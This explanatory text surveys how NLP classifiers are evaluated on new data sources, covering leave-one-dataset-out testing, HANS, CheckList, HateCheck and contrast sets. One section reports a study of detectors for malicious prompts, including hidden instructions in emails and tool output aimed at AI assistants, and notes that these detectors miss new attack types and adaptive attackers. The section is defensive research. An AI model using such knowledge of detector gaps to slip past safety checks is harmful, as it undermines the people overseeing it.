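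A single left-out source may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-dataset-out testing therefore gives every source a turn. With datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, an evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Remove examples that occur in more than one dataset.
2. Set $D_i$ aside and train a classifier on all the others. Choose its settings and threshold without looking at $D_i$.
3. Score that classifier on $D_i$.
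4. Repeat for every $i$, and report all $K$ scores as well as their average.

In symbols, with $M$ for the chosen metric and $f_{-i}$ for the classifier trained without $D_i$, the scores are

$$\text{LODO}_i=M(f_{-i},\,D_i).$$

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation also trains several classifiers and tests each on examples it has not seen. But it shuffles all the datasets together before dividing them into five parts, so the training data includes other examples from the same dataset as each test example.

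### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the procedure to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful material or emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The 18 datasets contain 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin ran each prompt through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the 4,096 numbers, called activations, that one layer computed at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression learned a weight for each activation and classified the prompt by the weighted sum.

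The ROC AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, but it fell to 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn. The share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin found gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

| Source of activations | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap (points) |
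|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four classifiers' cross-validation scores are within 0.003 of each other, so they don't show that the Qwen classifiers would do so much worse on a new dataset. The true gaps may be somewhat larger, because Fomin reports the layer with the best leave-one-dataset-out accuracy for each model, which lets the test data influence the choice. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had an exact copy in another dataset. These copies stay in training when the prompt's own dataset is left out.

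The ROC AUC values pool predictions from all the left-out datasets, which can itself change the values. Accuracy by dataset is more informative. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, and the Llama classifier's accuracy on them ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6%. The standard deviation between datasets is about 16 points, so even if the 17 were a random sample of possible sources, the mean would have a standard error of about 4 points. Fomin's 95% interval for the ROC AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, is far narrower because it accounts for the sampling of prompts but not for which datasets happen to exist.

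Success on a dataset also does not carry over from one language model to another. The classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the one built on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

### How the classifier could tell datasets apart

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. The datasets are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset of each prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The source was still recognisable 89.1% of the time from the raw activations, which the main classifier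 used.

Single-class datasets do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. On five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training.

Showing that the main classifier uses the dataset's identity is harder. Fomin removed the 16 activation directions that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, though it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the dataset directions carried only shortcuts, removing them should have improved accuracy. They therefore seem to overlap with the directions that identify attacks, so that removing them damages those too.

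Fomin tried seven fixes in all.

| Fix | Change on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the features so that a second network cannot name the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, by the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
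| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete 22 features that looked like shortcuts (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. Fomin looked for suspicious features by measuring how much of its weight each feature kept when each dataset in turn was left out of training. In the Llama classifier, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted sparse features lost at least half their weight in at least one round. Deleting all the features identified this way changed the average ROC AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features replaced them, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

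Leaving out a single dataset may still be too easy a test. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful material. The classifier caught 71.1% of such requests when one of these datasets was left out and the other stayed in training, but 44.6% when both were left out. Leaving out both is the more relevant test for someone who expects a new kind of attack rather than new examples of a familiar one. Fomin points out that neither test covers an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

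### Pretrained language models on new sources

In an early systematic test of this kind for language, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) compared older models with pretrained transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. On a sentence-similarity task, the score of an LSTM, one of the older models, fell by more than 35% on OOD data, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller gaps between in-distribution and OOD scores.

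The conclusion that pretraining improves robustness holds for the changes in that study. BERT can keep a steady accuracy across MNLI genres while relying heavily on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT on MNLI, and the copies averaged only 19% on sentences with subject and object swapped. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the older ones.

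### Worst-group accuracy

Populations that seem new are often already in the training data in small numbers. Koh and colleagues call a change in their proportions a subpopulation shift, and measure performance under it by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

Koh and colleagues' main language example is CivilComments, a collection of about 450,000 online comments that crowd workers labelled as toxic or not. They group the comments by which of eight identities they mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White), regardless of who wrote them, and then divide each group by label, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Without the division by label, a model could have the same accuracy on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

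A standard model, DistilBERT, classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in its worst group. Part of this 36-point gap came from class imbalance rather than prejudice learned from the data. Toxic comments are a minority, and the model was worse at them whatever they mentioned. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally in training, without using the identities mentioned, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%.

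Error rates still differed between identities. Models trained to balance the two labels wrongly flagged 28% of non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 7% of those that mention Christians. Koh and colleagues caution that comments about some groups may be harder to label consistently, and that they had too little data to check this by training a separate model on each group.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when groups are small. The smallest of the 16 groups has 520 test comments, so an accuracy of 56% on it has a standard error of about 2 points. The lowest of 16 noisy estimates tends to be below the lowest true accuracy. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses worst-group accuracy on the same 16 groups to compare training methods.

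### Slices inside one benchmark

Many benchmarks come without labelled groups. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, find slices automatically by clustering questions on which a model makes similar predictions. They then calculate a score called Harmony, meant to show whether the average represents the slices. With $a_i$ for the accuracy on slice $i$, $w_i$ for its share of the questions, $\mu$ for overall accuracy and $b$ for a scale set by the spread of the accuracies,

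$$p_i\propto w_i\,e^{-\left((a_i-\mu)/b\right)^2},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i .$$

$H$ is 1 when all $k$ slices have equal weight $p_i$, and falls towards 0 as one slice dominates.

Researchers tested 36 language models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed some near-duplicate questions, most heavily from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on the medical benchmark PubMedQA. A PubMedQA score thus depends more than a BoolQ score on how many questions of each kind the benchmark's makers happened to include.

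Harmony can be misleading as a warning about uneven performance, though. If a model scores 90% and 50% on two slices of equal size, both scores are 20 points from the 70% average, so the slices get equal weight and $H$ is 1, although the average describes neither slice. If the model scores 80% on both slices but one holds 90% of the questions, $H$ is only 0.47, although the average is exactly right for each. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend Harmony as a supplement to the scores on each slice, and a user should ask for those scores. Because all the slices come from the benchmark itself, equal scores across them are no evidence of how the model would perform on a new source.

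### Choosing the shifts that hurt most

By 2023, researchers were assembling standard collections of OOD tests for language. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 13 test datasets for eight tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier tests were too easy and built BOSS, which covers five tasks and has one training dataset and three OOD datasets for each. They wanted large, varied training data and test data from clearly different sources. Among the remaining candidates, they gave priority to the datasets on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

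For sentiment analysis, a model called T5-large was trained on Amazon product reviews, scored 90.9% on held-out reviews from the same source, and was also tested on six other datasets.

| Test dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 2 | 95.6% | no |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 2 | 92.7% | no |
| Yelp (reviews) | 3 | 89.3% | no |
| SST (film review sentences) | 3 | 75.2% | yes |
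| SemEval (tweets) | 3 | 49.9% | yes |
| DynaSent (partly written to fool models) | 3 | 47.4% | yes |

Average accuracy is 75.0% on all six datasets and 57.5% on the three in BOSS. Selecting hard datasets is reasonable for a benchmark because it leaves future models room to improve, but it means the BOSS average doesn't show how much accuracy a model typically loses on a new source. WILDS has the same limitation, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets where the change lowered performance only slightly. They had found only modest drops for many changes of product category, user or time period in Amazon and Yelp reviews.

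Yuan and colleagues also found that five training methods designed for robustness did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. On some pairs of datasets, OOD scores rose steadily with ID scores, but when models trained on MNLI were tested on ANLI, OOD scores first fell and then rose as ID scores increased. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still presents BOSS as a notable OOD benchmark for language models.

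### Harder data or a less robust model?

A model can lose accuracy on a new source because the new examples are harder for everyone. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two explanations with a second reference point. The source drop compares the new score with the model's score on its own source. The target drop compares it with the score of a model trained on the new source. They differ by the difference in difficulty:

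$$\text{source drop}=\text{target drop}+(\text{score within source}-\text{score within target}).$$

In their example, a model scores 90 on its own source, A, and 75 on both B and C.

| New source | Score of a model trained there | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The model does better on C than a model trained on C, so it is odd to call it fragile. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models on seven language tasks. They found that a large source drop often occurs because the target is harder, and that challenge sets tend to overstate how fragile models are. Drops that a harder target could not explain were still common in every task.

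Measuring a full target drop requires enough labelled data from the new source to train a model. Koh and colleagues need less because they replace only part of the training data with examples from the new source, and they keep the test set fixed. For the satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 58.3% on images from the training period and 32.3% on later ones, a difference of 26 points. A model trained on images from both periods reached 48.6% on the later images, which recovers about 16 of those points. The other ten may remain because the later images are harder or because the model has to fit both periods at once.

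Koh and colleagues found that models trained on records of police stops in New York performed very differently across racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the groups with the worst performance did not reduce the differences, which the researchers attribute to noisier data, possibly a result of biased policing.

Fomin's results hold up fairly well against the objection about difficulty. On the dataset with the largest gap, the classifier scored 94.5% when it was trained on other examples from that dataset and 69.1% when it was not. The two figures come from different samples of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

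Differences in labelling are harder to rule out, since a model trained on the new source also learns its annotators' conventions. The malicious label in Fomin's datasets covers anything from requests for dangerous information to attempts to draw out political bias. A classifier that disagrees with the labels in a left-out dataset may be applying the definition it learned elsewhere. The same could be true of sentiment. If "neutral" means a middling rating in product reviews but no opinion in tweets, some of T5-large's errors on SemEval come from this difference in definition. Measuring the effect would require one set of annotators to relabel samples from both sources.

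### What is left out for a model trained on the web?

For a classifier trained only on labelled examples, any data outside those examples are left out. A large language model is also trained on much of the web, often including public test sets, and its developers may not disclose the training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) deals with this by explicitly assuming that its two OOD benchmarks are out-of-distribution for the models it tests.

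One response is to define the change in data relative to the examples in the prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models labelled film reviews from one dataset and asked them to classify reviews from another. Small models lost up to 36% in performance, while larger models largely maintained theirs. Each score is based on 100 examples, and the two datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, are more similar than their names suggest, because SST's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes website.

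Calderon et al. and Yuan et al. both compared prompted language models with smaller models fine-tuned for one task. The fine-tuned models were better on the source they were trained on, but the prompted models were often better on new sources. There are two possible explanations, which the comparison alone can't distinguish. A few examples in a prompt may specialize a model less to their source than thousands of training examples do, or the language models may have already seen data from the "new" sources during training.

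*aiXamine* (2025), a testing service for language models, bases its OOD score on SST-2 sentences rewritten in unusual styles, for instance with "doth" for "do". A model is less likely to have seen the exact rewritten sentences, but the opinions, films and labels stay the same, so this is closer to a test of edited inputs than of a new source.

The surest way to keep test text out of the training data is to use text written after the model was trained, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did with new Wikipedia text in their 2026 study of shortcuts and memorisation. Such text may still match the training data in style and subject. Private data can differ in both, but other researchers can't check the results.

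Fomin's experiment needs the same qualification. The datasets are public, and Llama may have been trained on some of them before Fomin fitted any classifier to its activations. The procedure left out each dataset's labelled prompts only when fitting the logistic regression. The score of 0.912 therefore estimates performance on a new collection of labelled prompts, and could be optimistic for prompts that were not in Llama's training data.

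## Challenge sets built around a suspected weakness

To find out why a model fails on new data, researchers can build a challenge set, which starts from a guess about the cause. They suspect that a model follows a particular wrong rule and write test examples to check. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the suspected rule precisely enough to predict its answers.
2. Write examples on which the rule gives the wrong answer.
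3. Add controls, which are similar examples on which the rule gives the right answer.
4. Score the two halves separately.

For the cow and camel photos, the suspected rule is "grass means cow". The first half shows cows on sand and camels on grass, and the controls show cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that uses only the background gets 0% on the first half and 100% on the controls. A model whose errors come from the new photos being harder to classify, perhaps because they are blurred, should do badly on both.

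### HANS and the word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used this design for HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). HANS is the challenge set on which a hundred near-identical copies of BERT later got very different scores. They suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and they tested three versions of this rule, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

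| The premise supposedly entails | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
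| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

Training on MNLI favors such a rule, because 2,158 training examples support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut based on negation.

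HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the correct label and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template with different nouns and verbs to produce 1,000 examples per template, or 30,000 in all. They chose words that make sense in any combination, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" as implausible without using the premise. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the grammatical patterns the templates need.

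The table below compares four models trained on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; SPINN, which uses a grammatical parse; and BERT. Each HANS cell gives the model's accuracy on examples where the rule is right, then on examples where it is wrong.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 | 50% |
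| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 | 55% |

BERT's 16% on lexical overlap is an average over five templates. It got 39% right on sentences with "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got none right when the subject and object were swapped.

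### Why the average misleads

These models averaged 50% because they answered "entailment" almost every time, consistently following the suspected rule. A model that guessed would also average 50%, but it would get about half of each column right.

The average can also hide a change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) removed examples from MNLI until all three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap, then retrained BERT on the rest.

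| BERT trained on | Rule is right | Rule is wrong | Average on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of MNLI | 97.7% | 32.4% | 65.0% |
| balanced MNLI | 79.1% | 48.8% | 63.9% |

They took the slightly lower average as evidence that word overlap is not the main cause of BERT's failures. The separate scores suggest a more complicated answer, because balancing the data weakened BERT's tendency to answer "entailment" but left it about as poor at telling the two kinds of example apart. The share of HANS examples it labelled "entailment" fell from 83% to 65%. Before the change, it gave that label 30 percentage points more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, and afterwards the difference was 28 points.

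### Are the sentences fair?

Templates can produce odd English, such as the HANS premise "The senators paid in the office danced", which many people have to read twice. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested people on a sample. Three linguists scored 97%. Crowd workers scored 76%, not counting the many who failed simple control questions. The same kind of worker scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder than ordinary NLI for people too. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), so awkward wording alone would not explain why the models got nearly everything right in one half and nearly everything wrong in the other.

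### Training on similar examples

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the MNLI training data. After this, BERT and ESIM scored 99% or more on every part of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. DA still got only 26% on the difficult lexical overlap examples, because it ignores word order and so cannot tell a sentence's subject from its object.

These near-perfect scores could mean that the models had learned some grammar, or only that they had learned the templates. To find out, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested the models on those. BERT's accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on subject-object swaps that it had not seen in training, but fell from 100% to 0% on passives where the answer is "entailment". The added data had contained only passives with the opposite answer, so BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive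 premise means "non-entailment".

Another research group's sentences compare two animals or people ("more nasty than"). On those where word overlap is misleading, the full set of added examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### The NLI stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from a model's mistakes rather than from a hypothesis about grammar, as HANS did. They read 100 examples that a leading MNLI model got wrong and sorted them by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%, while 26% had no obvious cause. They then wrote programs to generate large numbers of examples of six kinds, and tested six models on them. The accuracies below are for examples based on MNLI's familiar genres, except in the numerical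 reasoning test, where the premises came from algebra problems.

| Test | Construction | Model whose errors they read | Range of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | none | 74% | 64–74% |
| Word overlap | add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47% | 47–58% |
| Negation | add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 40% | 40–52% |
| Length mismatch | add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48% | 48–64% |
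| Spelling | introduce a typing error into the hypothesis | 51% | 51–68% |
| Antonyms | replace a word with its opposite | 15% | 6–36% |
| Numerical reasoning | change a quantity or add "more than" or "less than" | 21% | 21–31% |

The best model on MNLI was the worst of the six on four of the tests. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because Naik and colleagues had designed the tests around its errors, and a challenge set built from one model's mistakes doesn't compare that model fairly with others.

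The results also show why controls matter. Much of the loss on the negation test comes from irrelevant extra words rather than negation. If the word "not" were the main problem, models would have predicted "contradiction" too often, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models predicted "neutral" too often instead, as they did when the added words were "and true is true". For every model, at least half of the loss on the negation test also appeared on the word overlap test, which adds no negation.

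The additions gave human annotators little trouble. Annotators agreed with the intended label on 91% of a sample from the word overlap test and 85% of a sample from the length test, close to their agreement on ordinary MNLI. Pretrained encoders still do worse with such additions. In Delbari and Pilehvar's experiments, RoBERTa scored 87.5% on MNLI, but 63% with "and true is true" added to the hypothesis and 57% with "and false is not true".

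### Unfamiliar wording or a missing ability?

No ordinary writer ends a sentence with "and true is true", so a model may fail such a test only because it has never met the phrase. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a check. Take a model that fails a challenge set, continue its training on a small number of examples from that set, and then test it on new examples from both the challenge set and the original data. They distinguish three outcomes:

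- The model now does well on both. The original training data lacked variety, and the model could learn what was missing.
- Neither score changes. The model has a weakness that a few examples do not fix.
- The score on the original data falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one contains a shortcut that the other lacks.

For ESIM, 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation, with little loss on MNLI. Spelling errors and length mismatch gave the second outcome. Numerical reasoning gave the third: ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but got much worse on MNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentences, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that the challenge set had shortcuts of its own. Three hand-written rules about the wording scored over 80% on it. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?*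 (2021) reports the third outcome for RoBERTa on inferences from tables, where a few hundred edited examples improved accuracy on edited data and lowered it on the original data.

The first outcome is also less reassuring than it seems. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on MNLI after adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" appended. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, nearly its MNLI score. When they changed the phrase in the test to "and green is not red", it scored 49%. The model had learned to ignore one phrase rather than irrelevant phrases in general. Inoculation is therefore more informative if the final test uses wording absent from the extra training, as in McCoy and colleagues' test on held-out templates.

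### What a failing classifier may still have learned

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that low OOD accuracy is not good evidence that a model has failed to generalise. A classifier such as BERT has an encoder, which turns each sentence pair into a list of 768 numbers, and a small final layer (the head), which draws boundaries between the labels. Delbari and Pilehvar froze encoders trained on MNLI, discarded the head, and fitted new linear boundaries using labelled examples from each challenge set.

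| BERT trained on MNLI | Original head | New boundary | New boundary, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |

They conclude that the encoder had captured the relevant distinctions but the head put its boundaries in the wrong place for these data. That would also explain why training runs differ so much. Two copies of BERT that scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS both reached about 95% with a new boundary. The method did not succeed on PAWS, a challenge set for detecting paraphrases, where the new boundary reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% when the labels were shuffled.

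Separability may not show that the model knows the task, and the same doubt applies to inoculation. All the examples from one HANS template have the same label, so a boundary could classify every example correctly just by distinguishing the 30 templates. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also destroys the link between template and label. Fitting the boundary on some templates and testing it on others would be a better check. The original head's accuracy is also what matters to anyone deploying the classifier. Delbari and Pilehvar acknowledge that finding the right boundary takes labelled data from the new source. Their result is a reason to try a simple correction before training a new model, but it doesn't make the uncorrected model robust.

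### CheckList

HANS and the stress tests apply only to NLI. An earlier paper also called *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method borrowed from software testing. A tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each. The table gives examples for sentiment analysis, with the failure rates of three commercial services.

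| Type of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple examples with known labels | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not be negative | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Invariance: a change that should not affect the answer | replace one place name in a tweet with another | 7% | 21% | 15% |
| Directional expectation: a change that should move the answer a known way | add "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 1% | 35% | 5% |

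Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input, so testers can run them on any text they have, even if it is unlabeled.

BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, correctly classified 92% and 94% of the review sentences that contain a negation. But BERT failed on 85% of the test sentences like the one about the plane, and RoBERTa failed on 30% of those with neutral words between the negation and the praise. Natural examples usually contain other clues to the sentiment, which the simple tests remove.

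A failure doesn't always mean that a model lacks an ability, though. The same two models failed more than 95% of the tests that expect "neutral" for sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but they had been trained only on positive and negative labels. A failure rate also doesn't estimate how often users will encounter the problem, since the tester decides how many examples of each kind to write.

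CheckList helped people find faults. In a session of about five hours, a Microsoft team found new bugs in its sentiment service, which had already been through many rounds of testing. In a separate experiment, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. *AutoTestForge* (2025) notes, however, that templates are complicated to design and that it is hard to capture how different abilities interact.

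### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, applied the idea to classifiers that detect hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They based 29 tests on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and a review of earlier research. Eighteen tests cover ways to express hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". After five annotators had checked every test case, 3,728 remained.

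| Model | Hateful cases | Non-hateful cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT, second training set | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective (Google Jigsaw) | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |

Hateful cases make up 68.8% of the set, so a program that labeled everything hateful would have higher overall accuracy than three of these four models. Perspective has the highest overall accuracy, but it misclassified 96% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and more than 80% of sentences that quote or describe hate speech to object to it. A moderation system with these errors would delete replies from people who stand up to abuse.

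Röttger and colleagues also used the templates to change only the group named in a sentence. The first BERT model classified 35% of these sentences correctly when they were about women, and 69–74% when they were about any of the other six groups.

### Language models on HateCheck in 2025 and 2026

In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5 still misclassified between 77% and 94% of the cases in which someone quotes hate speech to condemn it.

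More recent models score much higher on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the mean of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 68.9% for Perspective, calculated from its 2020 figures. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen it in training.

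Röttger and colleagues had warned that a good score on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses the tests look for. Wang and Song found a weakness that remained behind the high scores. They took the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups and calculated how much more often a model errs on group $g$ than on the same sentence about the others:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac16\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right)$$

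Here $T$ is the set of templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model is wrong on template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 if it is right. On hateful sentences about women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. The models also gave reasons for their answers. On 30 templates, Hy4 missed hate against women but caught it for another group. In 22 of these, its explanation described the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

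Other apparent faults came from the test. HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, which explains most of the apparent difference between groups in how often models flagged harmless sentences. Most of that difference disappeared on the shared templates. All four models were wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of these cases were abuse of an individual, which the models tended to label hateful but HateCheck labels non-hateful. A user whose definition of hate speech includes such abuse would not count those as errors.

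High scores in English may not carry over to other languages either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which often have no direct equivalent. On one language in *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test set for Southeast Asia, a Gemini model caught 93% of implicitly hateful statements and a DeepSeek model caught 29%. Those figures cover only hateful statements, so they do not show whether the Gemini model was better at telling hateful statements from harmless ones or just more likely to label any statement hateful.

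### Weaknesses that nobody suspected

All of these tests depend on someone thinking of the right weakness. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates part of that work. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that can check any text for the pattern. The system keeps the patterns associated with a label in two separate samples. It then has a language model edit each pattern out of examples without changing the correct label, and measures whether the classifier becomes less likely to predict the associated label.

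On MNLI, the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on only six. The patterns included word overlap and negation. On film reviews, the system correctly reported finding no pattern that the classifier used. Finding word overlap again is weak evidence that the method can uncover unknown faults, since the language model that proposed the patterns had probably been trained on papers about MNLI's shortcuts. The method also finds only patterns that a short program can detect, so it would miss a fault like the excess errors on women, where a model's prediction for the same words changes depending on whom they describe.

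## Testing with small edits to existing examples

A researcher who suspects no particular weakness can still change one detail in an existing test example and see how the model responds. If the example is a photo of a cow on grass, the model's answer should stay the same when the researcher replaces the grass with sand, but it should change when they replace the cow with a camel.

| Model | Grass becomes sand | Cow becomes camel |
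|---|---|---|
| Uses the animal's shape | "cow" (right) | "camel" (right) |
| Uses the background | "camel" (wrong) | "cow" (wrong) |
| Answers "cow" to everything | "cow" (right) | "cow" (wrong) |

An edit that should not change the answer can reveal that a model's output depends on something irrelevant. But a model that always gives the same answer passes the sand test and all of CheckList's invariance tests, so a test also needs edits that should change the answer, which can reveal that the model fails to use something relevant. Deleting nouns or shuffling words is a different kind of test, because the damaged example may no longer have a right answer.

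### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew a dataset well, in most cases its creators, edit its test examples by hand. Each edit usually changes the correct answer but is small enough that any shortcut in the original tends to remain. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

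One pair tests a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The two sentences differ only in the words after "with", but the parser has to attach the "with" phrase to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency".

Gardner and colleagues preferred experts to crowd workers because experts know which abilities the dataset was meant to test. They also kept models out of the editing, since choosing edits that one model fails would make the test specific to that model's weaknesses. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours.

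Their strictest score, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. With $C_1,\dots,C_N$ for the sets and $f$ for the model,

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\prod_{(x,y)\in C_k}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y].$$

They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows results for six of the datasets. Scores are percentages, and the DROP scores include credit for partly correct answers.

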